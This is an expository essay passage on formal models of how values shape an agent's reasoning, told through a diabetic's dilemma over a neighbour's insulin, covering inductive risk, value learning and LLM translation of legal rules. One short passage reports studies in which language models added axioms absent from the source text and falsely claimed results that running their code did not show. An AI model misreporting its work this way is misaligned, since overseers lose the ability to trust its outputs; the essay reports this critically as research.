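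The extra freedom makes the first objection more serious. Someone who can switch each attack on or off separately can produce many more outcomes, and no longer has to treat arguments with the same value alike. It is safer to add contexts only where there is an independent reason for them. In Hal's case, A and B could attack each other. B's attack would succeed when the chance that Carla has no spare is below 0.95, and A's would succeed when it is above. The threshold comes from the weights in the utility table, so the model uses numbers again, but only to settle the conflict between the two lives. The audience's ranking still determines what Hal owes for the insulin.

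## How values decide which information an agent seeks and accepts

The models described so far take Hal's information as given and then apply his values to it. But Hal could look in Carla's fridge for a spare dose before he decides, and whether that is worth the time depends on what he values. His values also affect how sure he must be that she has a spare dose before he acts as if she does. In some models, his values also determine which facts he reasons from, which is much harder to defend.

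### Whether to look first

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it chooses. For a check with possible results e,

value of the check = Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) − max EU(a),

where EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action a after result e, and max picks out the best available action.

Without checking, Hal's best option is to take the insulin, with an expected loss of 15. Suppose he can look in the fridge to find out whether Carla has a spare dose. With probability 0.9 he finds one and takes the insulin, for a loss of 5. If there is none, he leaves the insulin and dies, for a loss of 100, because taking it would bring a loss of 105. His expected loss with the check is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, so the check is worth 0.5.

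Checking the fridge is worth so little because both deaths have the same weight. If Hal finds no spare and leaves the insulin, he dies instead of Carla, so he avoids only the loss of 5 for taking her property. If a death he causes counts double, taking the insulin unchecked has an expected loss of 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25. With the check he never causes a death, so the expected loss stays at 14.5 and the check is worth 10.5.

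| What Hal values | Best expected cost without checking | With checking | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carla's life has no weight** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Both deaths cost 100** | 15 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| **A death he causes costs 200** | 25 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| **At most a 5 per cent chance of causing a death** | 100 | 14.5 | 85.5 |

In the last row, the cap on risk does not allow Hal to take the insulin without checking first, so checking gives him a nine in ten chance of living.

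These figures also determine what risk of dying he should accept in order to look. If both deaths count as a loss of 100, he should look only if that risk is below about 0.6 per cent. If a death he causes counts double, he should accept a risk of up to about 12 per cent.

A check has no value if no result would change the choice. Finding an empty insulin box would raise the chance that Carla has no spare from 0.1 to 0.25, but Hal would still take the insulin, even if a death he causes counts double, so he has no reason to look for boxes. An agent that follows the worst-case rule sees no value in opening the fridge either, even though looking would save Hal's life nine times in ten. Its worst result is a loss of 100 whether it leaves the insulin without looking or looks and finds no spare.

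Values can justify a search that will probably fail. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds this argument in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry without certainty that it can succeed. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of a failed search, inquiry is rational even if the chance of success is one in a thousand.

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, because the agent can always look and then do what it would have done anyway. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions for this result, including that the agent's actions don't affect how likely the facts are. The guarantee can also fail when other people react to the search. If Hal's rummaging wakes a neighbour who locks up the insulin, Hal would have been better off not looking.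 A duty that begins only when the agent knows something can also give it a reason to stay ignorant.

### How sure is sure enough

Hal can settle the question by looking in the fridge, but most checks leave some doubt, so an agent must decide when its evidence is good enough to act on. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision requires values. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone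 had asked them this.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the name *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A short calculation turns Rudner's point into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the cost of wrongly accepting it and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If being right costs nothing, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is better if

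(1 − p)A < pR, which means p > A ÷ (A + R).

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis carries a loss of 9 and wrongly rejecting it carries a loss of 1, the agent should act on the hypothesis only when its probability exceeds 0.9. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

When correct decisions also carry losses, A is the extra loss from wrongly accepting a hypothesis, and R is the extra loss from wrongly rejecting it. Take the hypothesis that Carla has a spare dose. If it is false, taking the insulin gives a loss of 105 and leaving it gives a loss of 100, so A is 5. If it is true, leaving the insulin gives a loss of 100 and taking it gives a loss of 5, so R is 95. Hal should act on the hypothesis if its probability exceeds A ÷ (A + R), which is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. If a death he causes counts double, A rises to 105 and the threshold to 0.525.

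An agent can be right to act on a hypothesis without believing it. With a threshold of 0.05, Hal should take the insulin if the chance that Carla has a spare is 0.06, but nobody would say he believes she has one. Isaac Levi used this distinction to argue against Rudner. As Douglas explains in *Values in Science*, Levi thought scientists should judge evidence by shared "canons of inference", whatever the wider consequences.

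The distinction is harder to maintain in a machine that reasons with yes-or-no beliefs and then acts on them. To believe that no cyclist is on its right, a car must rule out every possible world that contains one, and someone has to decide how unlikely those worlds must be before the car can ignore them. In the usual logics, an agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so if it accepts seven independent statements, each with a probability of 0.9, it believes that all seven are true, although the chance of that is only about 0.48.

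Statistical tests involve the same trade-off. The philosopher Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* discusses experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives, which may lead to needless regulation, but more false negatives, which may leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical. Changing the standard reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, researchers need a better test, such as one with more animals, and must again decide whether the extra information is worth the resources needed to get it.

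### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey concluded instead from Rudner's examples that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe is the same whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys. If the probability that it is safe must be at least 0.999 for children and 0.9 for monkeys, and it is 0.95, the vet should use the batch and the doctor shouldn't. The laboratory gives one of them the wrong advice whether it accepts or rejects the hypothesis, but both can decide correctly if it reports the probability.

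Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

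Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists take inductive risks long before they report anything, when they choose a method, decide whether data are sound or interpret an ambiguous result. The people who receive the final probability never see these choices and can't correct for them. *Individual values and inductive risk* nevertheless defends Jeffrey's response again, using theories of rational belief. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments.

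Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject Rudner's conclusion altogether. They point out that a significance threshold usually decides whether an experiment found a real difference, not whether scientists should accept a theory, which takes support from many kinds of evidence. They also argue that social values don't help to settle a question that the evidence can't. This is a good defence of scientists who can wait for more evidence, but Hal and a self-driving car in traffic have to act without waiting.

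Jeffrey's advice still helps inside a single machine. A camera system that reports "no cyclist" has already applied a threshold, which its designers may have chosen for a slow delivery robot. If it instead reports a 3 per cent chance of a cyclist, a car using the system can apply a threshold that fits its own speed and weight. But Douglas's point still applies to the 3 per cent figure, because someone had to decide which blurred shapes in the training images counted as cyclists.

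*A Logic for Using Information*, by Buda and Primiero, presents a formal model in which such thresholds can be used. It describes a computer system as a series of levels, each with its own users, from the hardware up to the finished product. A statement holds to degree α if it is true in at least that share of the states that users at a level can reach. When the statement is true in some of these states and false in others, designers must decide whether to pass it or its negation to the level above. Buda and Primiero mention a rule that passes the statement on if its degree exceeds 0.5, but they leave the choice to the designers. By the formula above, and if every state is equally likely, a cut-off of 0.5 treats both errors as equally bad, which would be a strange assumption where cyclists are concerned.

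### Arguing from chosen facts

Values affect reasoning more directly when people pick the facts that suit them, a habit known as *motivated reasoning*. Zurek and Wyner (2022) model this habit in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*. In their model, all agents draw on the same pool of propositions, but each agent keeps only those that meet its threshold for every value and builds its arguments from those. Wyner and colleagues later applied the same test to the effects of actions. The contractualist model also filters by value, but it filters out reasons rather than facts.

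In Zurek and Wyner's example, two agents consider propositions X, Y and Z in terms of two values, which might be privacy and law enforcement. Agent A's thresholds are 3 and −2, and agent B's are 2 and 1.

| | A's weights (privacy, law enforcement) | B's weights (privacy, law enforcement) |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Y** | 3, −1 | 3, 1 |
| **Z** | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A keeps X and Y and drops Z. Zurek and Wyner have B keep all three, but under their rule B should also drop Z, because Z's weight of 1 for privacy is below B's threshold of 2. The example would work as they intend if that threshold were 1.

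With this correction, suppose the rules "if X then Y" and "if Y then Z" are also available. B can argue from X to Z, but A stops at Y. B accepts everything A concludes, while A rejects Z, even though X, Y and Z don't contradict one another.

Zurek and Wyner also require that an agent's knowledge base never lead to a conclusion its values reject. If agent A accepts Y but rejects Z, it must give up the rule "if Y then Z", however well established that rule is. Suppose Hal knows that the fridge holds one dose of insulin, and that Carla will have none if he takes the only dose. If his filter rejects "Carla will have none if I take it", he must give up either the fact or the rule. He then takes the insulin and sees nothing wrong with doing so, whatever the real danger to Carla.

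This is a plausible description of how people argue. Zurek and Wyner state that they don't analyse whether the propositions an agent keeps are true, and they call their filter strict and idealised. A machine that reasoned this way would be dangerous, because its filter could remove the evidence needed to correct it.

### Telling relevance from bias

An agent still needs some filter because it can't reason from every fact it has. It can filter fairly by using the value of information, ignoring a question entirely if no answer to it would change the agent's choice. Hal may ignore the colour of the fridge for this reason. A biased filter drops one answer and keeps the other, as when Hal discards "Carla has no spare" but would have kept "Carla has a spare". Zurek and Wyner's filter can be biased in this way because it judges propositions one at a time.

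If a model stores probabilities separately from values, someone can test for the difference by changing the agent's values and running it again with the same evidence. The agent may make different checks, use a different threshold and choose a different action, but its probability that Carla has a spare should stay the same. A change in that probability would mean the agent is treating its wishes as evidence.

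Douglas similarly distinguishes indirect from direct roles for values. On her view, values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not count as evidence. Her reason, quoted in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, is that "wishing does not make it so". Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that the distinction fails and that value-based thresholds lead to wishful thinking anyway. For instance, someone who dislikes a conclusion could exaggerate the harm of wrongly accepting it and demand impossibly strong evidence. A formal model makes this harder, though not impossible, because the exaggerated harm is written down and should also affect the agent's other choices.

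The evidence in this test must include everything the agent observed. Suppose a quick glance into the fridge is right four times in five, and errors are independent. Hal looks twice and sees no spare, then looks a third time and sees one. Together, the three glances divide the odds of a spare by 4, but if he remembers only the last one, he multiplies the odds by 4. Zurek and Wyner's model at least defines the set of propositions that an agent's values exclude, so a designer could print that set next to the agent's conclusions.

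Jeffrey criticized the worst-case rule because an agent that follows it acts as if the world were as bad as possible *by its own values*. Two agents with the same evidence but different values may therefore act as if they faced different facts. Hal leaves the insulin, just as he would if he were certain that Carla had no spare. Jeffrey thought such extreme caution may sometimes be wise, but that nobody had worked out when.

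### Pausing to refine values

Hal may be unsure of his values as well as the facts. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it. If they divide it, one seems to gain whatever the other loses. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

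Their proof uses a framework developed by Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which actions, facts and outcomes are all propositions. Refinement splits an action A into two more specific actions, A₁ and A₂, with utilities u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that the agent does A₁ if it does A. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- *Reflection*: the current utility of A equals the expected value of q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂. The agent doesn't expect A to look better or worse on average after refinement.
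- *Uncertainty*: the agent thinks that u₁ and u₂ might differ.

If A is currently the best action, q is strictly between 0 and 1, and refinement is free, then the expected utility of the best action is strictly higher after refinement. Choosing A gives the agent a weighted average of the expected utilities of its two parts, while splitting A lets the agent choose the better part. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is above it whenever they differ.

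For Hal, "take the insulin" covers two actions. Taking it and ordering a replacement has an expected cost of 7, by the earlier figures, and taking it without ordering one costs 15. If he is equally likely to do either, the unrefined action has an expected cost of 11. Once he sees the difference, he can choose the first and reduce his expected cost by 4.

In this example, Hal has found a better option and judged it by the same weights, so his values haven't changed. London and Mohseni also allow refinement to change valuations, but their proof needs only a finer set of options, so it shows less about reflecting on values than the theorem's name suggests.

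Reflection on a weight alone is more like looking in the fridge. Suppose Hal thinks a death he causes is equally likely to count as a loss of 100 or 1,500, and that reflection would settle which. Without reflection, he uses the average of 800 and takes the insulin, with an expected loss of 85. With reflection, he takes the insulin if the answer is 100, for an expected loss of 15, and leaves it if the answer is 1,500, for a loss of 100. The average is 57.5, so reflection is worth 27.5. If the two candidates were 100 and 200, he would take the insulin in both cases and reflection would be worth nothing. The calculation assumes that losses under the two views share a scale, which is often doubtful.

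The theorem fails if the agent can't control the distinction it has drawn. Hal could split "take the insulin" into "take it when Carla has a spare", with a loss of 5, and "take it when she has none", with a loss of 105. The weighted average is 15, as it should be, but he can't choose the version with the loss of 5. Because facts and actions are both propositions in this framework, a modeller has to specify which distinctions the agent can control.

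The reflection assumption can also fail. A motivated reasoner may know that, given time, it always finds reasons for what it already wanted, so it expects its favourite action to look better after reflection. The apparent gain may then be self-deception. Even when both assumptions hold, the agent gains only on average, since refinement may reveal that both versions of an action are worse than it thought. London and Mohseni call acting without refinement "strictly dominated", but a dominated option is normally one that does no better in any case and worse in some.

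Another proof shows that refinement may remove a conflict between values by revealing an action that is best on all of them, such as a kind way of telling a painful truth. The proof assumes that the agent already gives some probability to finding such an action, so the result does not help when no such action exists.

The proof of the bargaining result is flawed because it relies on the claim that Nash's standard solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, never leaves either side worse off when more agreements become possible. If the best agreement gives each side 0.75 and refinement adds one that gives the first side 1 and the second 0.7, the product rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, but the second side is worse off. Two sides in symmetrical positions can still both gain on average, but neither is guaranteed to gain in a particular case.

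The agent would also think forever if refinement had no penalty, because it would expect another gain from each further refinement that meets the conditions. London and Mohseni therefore add a penalty for each refinement, which for Hal would mostly be the risk of falling into a coma before he acts. If the expected gains shrink steadily towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the penalty. With gains of 4, 2 and 1 and a penalty of 1.5, it refines twice and comes out 3 ahead. An agent following this rule can stop too soon if the gains don't shrink. If the first refinement is worth 1, the second is worth 10 and the penalty is 2, the agent should do both, but an agent that looks only one step ahead does neither.

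## Getting facts, values and weights into the model

Every calculation about Hal has used inputs that somebody wrote down: the statement that Carla has a spare dose, the norm against taking property, and the weights of 100 and 5. A working machine has to get its facts from sensors or documents, its norms from texts, and its weights from people's judgments or behaviour. Its reasoning then takes all three as given, so it can't correct a mistake in any of them.

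### From readings to predicates

Rules use *predicates*, such as "the patient refused her medication", which are true or false in a given situation. Sensors produce distances, sounds and images, which have to be converted into predicates before the rules can be applied. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot for elderly people that uses ten yes-or-no perceptions for this, including "low battery", "refused medication" and "persistent immobility". Ten such perceptions can distinguish at most 1,024 situations. "Persistent immobility" also contains a judgment about how long someone can sit still before the robot should react, which isn't visible in the rules.

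The robot treats any perception not on its list of true perceptions as false. If it fails to hear a refusal, it reasons as though the patient hadn't refused. Its information state is therefore always a single possible world, however little it has noticed. If Hal hasn't looked in the fridge, his choice would depend on how the predicate is worded. With "Carla has a spare dose", the model records that she has none, and by the figures in his table he leaves the insulin (a loss of 100, against 105 for taking it). With "Carla has no spare dose", the model records that she has one, and he takes the insulin.

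Ready-made software can also introduce errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a library function for geographical distance that returns zero metres for a point on the ground and a point 400 kilometres directly above it. A rule that requires a minimum distance would then treat a satellite directly overhead as if it were touching the ground.

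### Translating norms with language models

Translating a legal text into logic by hand is slow. An experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, according to Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. They had language models translate rules about customer complaints from an Australian telecommunications code, and compared the results with an expert translation containing 52 rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on similar clauses did best overall, producing 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion. Much stronger models exist now and would probably do better.

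The expert translation is an unreliable standard, though. One clause says that a supplier must explain its priorities to customers who dislike the time frame *or* who want their complaint treated as urgent. The experts encoded only the first group, so models that included the second were marked down. Horner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same copyright provisions. Only about 3% of their rules matched, even when compared by meaning rather than wording. After the coders settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%, so much of the disagreement was evidently about which predicates to use.

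Permissions are particularly hard to translate correctly. The instructions that Horner and colleagues gave the models include a sample translation of a ban on disclosing personal information, except as required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman. The exception only lifts the ban, but the sample makes disclosure *obligatory* when the ombudsman requests it. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports the same kind of error in a small language model that labelled 443 rules from institutional policies. The model labelled 86.9% of them correctly but classed 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, partly because "may" is ambiguous. Such errors can create dilemmas that the original text doesn't contain. If "staff may inform relatives" becomes "staff must inform relatives", it conflicts with every duty of confidentiality.

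### Errors that a valid derivation hides

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used one language-model agent to draft scenarios, facts and rules from the European Union's data protection regulation. Four other agents scored each draft from 0 to 100 on its scenario, format, logic and law. Drafts with an average above 70 went on to human reviewers. The average is a weak filter because a draft with three scores of 95 and a legal score of 0 would pass.

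One draft that the reviewers rejected concerns a manufacturer, SteelForm, which hires an outside health provider to examine its machine operators. SteelForm's personnel department then asks for the underlying medical details, such as anxiety scores and medication. The model's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Health professionals may process health data for occupational medicine.
2. Health professionals run this programme, so the programme's data processing is lawful.
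3. The personnel department receives the data through the programme.
4. So the personnel department may store and use them.

The conclusion follows from the rules in the draft, but it is legally wrong because the exception covers the health provider, not the employer. The draft represented the whole programme as one processor and had no place to record who was using the data, so checking the logic would not have exposed the mistake.

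In another draft, the facts were wrong. In the story, an online pharmacy's customer leaves the box for marketing emails unticked, and marketing is explicitly not necessary to fulfil her order. The extracted facts nevertheless included "necessary for contract performance" for the marketing emails, and the agents that checked the draft accepted this.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) notes that formal systems guarantee that a proof is valid but not that the translation is faithful. In that study, language models acting as judges caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes to the premises. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models translating legal texts added axioms with no basis in the source, including assumptions about harm. Some models also reported that a statement followed from the text, or contradicted it, when running their code showed neither. Running the solver outside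 the model prevents these false reports, but catching the unsupported axioms requires someone to compare them with the text.

People can miss these errors too. The Wolfram Language paper describes translations from January 2024 that its authors had accepted as correct. They found errors in three of them only while preparing the paper. One translation contained a compliance check that was trivially true, so passing it was not evidence of compliance.

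Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose an automatic check on translations of rules into logic. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The check helps find unstable translations, but it can miss an omission made in the first step. If the first logical version leaves out who is processing the data, the English made from it probably will too, and the two logical versions will agree.

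### Learning the weights of reasons

Even a faithful translation doesn't determine the weights. People often find it easier to say what someone should do in a particular case than to give autonomy a numerical weight, so some researchers estimate the weights from verdicts about cases. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, start from the philosophical view that the reasons for and against an action determine whether it is permissible. Each reason has a default weight, which other facts can change. An *amplifier* raises it, an *attenuator* lowers it, and an *undercutter* reduces it to zero.

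In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting beside you. The promise and your own pleasure each count 2 for eating it. Your niece's hunger counts 3 for giving it to her and her pleasure counts 2, but she stole a toy this morning, which counts 3 against. Eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts that reason, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which lowers its weight from 3 to 1. Giving her the cake now wins by 4 to 2, although the default weights haven't changed.

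Alcaraz and colleagues find the default weights with a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps ten candidate lists of weights, each weight between 0 and 5, and scores each list by how many training cases it gets right. It retains the better lists, combines parts of them, changes a weight at random, and repeats this for 100 generations.

They tested the method on artificial cases. A computer generated a large network of reasons and modifiers with known weights, drew 500 cases from it and calculated the verdicts. The algorithm received 200 cases without the weights and predicted the verdicts in the other 300. With 50 considerations in the network, it got roughly 90% right or better, and with 100 it stayed above 80%. The table shows the results for 50 considerations under four formulas for combining weights and, for comparison, how often the formulas gave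 the right verdict when every weight was 2.5.

| Formula | Learned weights | Every weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Additive** | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| **Multiplicative** | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| **First mixed formula** | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| **Second mixed formula** | 94.6% | 72.5% |

Most of the model's performance therefore comes from knowing which facts count for or against which actions. Alcaraz and colleagues say that good weights add 30 to 40 percentage points, but their own figures show 22 to 28. They take the links between facts and actions as given and suggest that experts could supply them, so the method automates the smaller part of the task, finding the weights.

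Accuracy also stayed above 90% when they replaced the verdicts in about 40% of the training cases with random ones. But random errors largely cancel out, so this result doesn't show that the algorithm can cope with a mistake that experts share. If they all give patients' autonomy too little weight, the algorithm will learn to do the same.

### The value-driven agent

The care robot with ten perceptions is a *value-driven agent*, which learns its priorities from ethicists' judgments. It has six possible actions, such as reminding the patient about her medication or notifying an overseer, and seven duties, including minimising harm and respecting her autonomy. A decision tree uses the perceptions to give each action a score on each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The robot then uses a learned *principle* to compare the actions in pairs, and performs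 the one that ranks highest.

The principle consists of one or more lists of lower bounds:

a is preferable to b if, for some list, score(a, d) − score(b, d) ≥ bound(d) for every duty d.

The bounds come from pairs of actions on which ethicists agree. A program called GenEth starts with every bound as low as possible, then raises some of them until the principle rejects every preference the ethicists rejected and still accepts every preference they endorsed.

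Suppose action A scores 1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, action B scores −1 and 2, and the ethicists prefer B. Subtracting A's scores from B's gives −2 and 3, and the reverse gives 2 and −3. Raising the lower bound on the autonomy difference to −2 is enough to accept B over A and reject A over B. But this bound alone would also accept an action that is slightly worse on both duties. Further cases have to rule that out, so the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

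Requiring ethicists to agree keeps their individual quirks out of the principle, but it also favours clear cases, and the robot has to extrapolate from those to unclear ones. The duty scores don't rest on such agreement, because the decision tree learned them from examples supplied by a single project ethicist. GenEth also needs consistent cases, whereas the genetic algorithm can work with contradictory ones.

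### Learning values from behaviour

Both methods rely on experts' verdicts. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) instead try to learn an agent's values by watching what it does. The first task is to learn what each value means in a given setting, which they call its *grounding*, and the second is to learn how much weight the agent gives to each value.

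For the first task, experts compare two courses of action on a single value and say how much better one is. The comparison takes the form of a number y between 0 and 1:

y = e^A(τ) ÷ (e^A(τ) + e^A(τ′)),

where A(τ) is how well course τ serves the value. If the two are equally good, y is 0.5, and if τ is better by one unit, y is about 0.73. A neural network learns a reward for each step so that the totals reproduce these numbers. A plain "τ is better" would leave out the size of the difference, which the second task needs.

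The second task uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The algorithm starts with guessed weights, computes how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts them until the simulated agent makes each choice as often as the observed one.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism, which favours good practice and proper equipment, against proximity, which favours rescuing people at all costs. The method recovered all six sets of weights they tried to within 0.002. In the second, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned drivers chose the same routes as the originals, apart from ties, but often for different reasons:

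| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 1, 0** | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| **0.67, 0.33, 0** | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| **0, 0.33, 0.67** | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability at all, yet the method gave sustainability a weight of 0.15. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who chooses them for speed appears to care somewhat about sustainability.

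These conditions are favourable because the simulated agents followed fixed weights, as the method assumes. The algorithm also had access to their complete decision rules, whereas a real observer would see only a sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results carry over to real data.

### Different weights, same choices

An example with two values shows why better data wouldn't always help. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a short route through the city, with a time cost of 1.8 and a fuel cost of 2.0, and a highway route with costs of 2.1 and 1.2. If a driver gives time a weight of w and fuel a weight of 1 − w, the highway is better when

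2.1w + 1.2(1 − w) < 1.8w + 2.0(1 − w), which means w < 0.73, approximately.

A driver with w = 0.7 and a driver with w = 0.1 will both take the highway every day, so watching them for ten years would not reveal the difference. If a tunnel opens with a time cost of 1.5 and a fuel cost of 2.0, the first driver switches to it (1.65, against 1.83 for the highway) and the second stays on the highway (1.29, against 1.95 for the tunnel). A machine that had learned the wrong weight would predict every trip correctly until the tunnel opened, and then predict the wrong route.

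Choices also depend on information, as Hal's case showed at the start, but the algorithm assumes that the agent and the observer have the same beliefs about what each action leads to. Suppose an observer sees Hal leave the insulin and assumes that he put the chance of Carla having no spare at 0.1. By the earlier calculation, the observer must conclude that Hal gives property a weight of at least 90. But if Hal thought the chance was 0.97, taking the insulin would have had an expected loss of 102, and the ordinary weight of 5 explains his choice. The observer would have mistaken Hal's false belief about whether Carla had a spare for an extreme concern for property.

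### Deep values and surface preferences

A language model that learns from people's choices faces a similar problem. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatment options. All these doctors happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that the patient wants explanations, or merely that they want family doctors.

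The benchmark deliberately creates this ambiguity and then removes it. A model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user prefers, say, an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. It must then predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally. Its prediction shows whether it attributed the earlier choices to the value or to the style. The values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties and from Schwartz's theory.

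Nine models followed the value in only 30% of trials, and every model scored below the 50% that guessing would give. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and showing the models more examples made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them outright to go by the deeper value raised it only to 33%. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have difficulty recognising the value behind a series of choices.

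The result is a reason for caution about learning values from examples, but a score of 30% doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were wrong. Value and style predict the user's choices equally well in the examples, so the examples don't show which one the user cares about. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw score. Human participants picked the expected option in 91% of cases, but their task was easier because the researchers told them the user's value in advance. The nine models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

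### Asking for reasons

When choices leave people's values unclear, one can ask people why they chose as they did. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to other people's expectations, and the choice looks the same either way. Preference rankings also leave out reasons, so a dispute about free speech and content moderation looks like a difference in taste.

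*Moral graph elicitation*, a method from the Meaning Alignment Institute, where Edelman works, collects reasons directly by having a chatbot interview people about what they would pay attention to in a concrete situation. The chatbot writes up each answer as a value. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The values are the nodes of the graph, and each arrow points to the value participants consider wiser in that context.

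This approach handles context and disagreement better than a list of weights, but it has weaknesses. Hal can't determine from the graph, or from any other ranking, how much risk to Carla is acceptable. The chatbot's questions and summaries may steer people. Some psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, hold that quick intuitions drive most moral judgments. If so, people may come up with their reasons afterwards. Edelman and colleagues concede that structured models of value like theirs are still mostly theoretical.

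It makes sense to base the model's structure on the reasons people give, which are better evidence of what their values are, and its weights on their choices, which are better evidence of how they trade one value against another. The cake experiments suggest that the structure matters more. Reasons and choices can also be checked against each other. If Hal says he left the insulin because Carla may have had no other dose, he may be giving that answer only because it sounds nobler than "it belongs to Carla". We could test this by seeing whether he still leaves the insulin when the fridge is full of it.

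## How much computation the reasoning needs

Even a model with accurate facts and well-chosen weights can't help Hal if it produces its answer after he has fallen into a coma. His case is small enough that computing time isn't a problem. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version has thirteen arguments and four values, and a computer can try all 24 rankings of the values instantly. But the amount of computation can grow much faster than the size of the case. An agent that can include or leave out each of 30 actions has over a billion possible plans, even if the order of the actions doesn't matter.

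### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plan breaks a rule. It groups them by how fast the work grows with n, the length of the input.

- **P**: Some algorithm answers the question in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call these problems *tractable*.
- **NP**: Whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the evidence may take much longer.
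- **coNP**: Whenever the answer is no, there is evidence of this kind, usually a counterexample.
- **PSPACE**: Some algorithm answers the question with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP, and every problem in NP or coNP is also in PSPACE. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Nearly all experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

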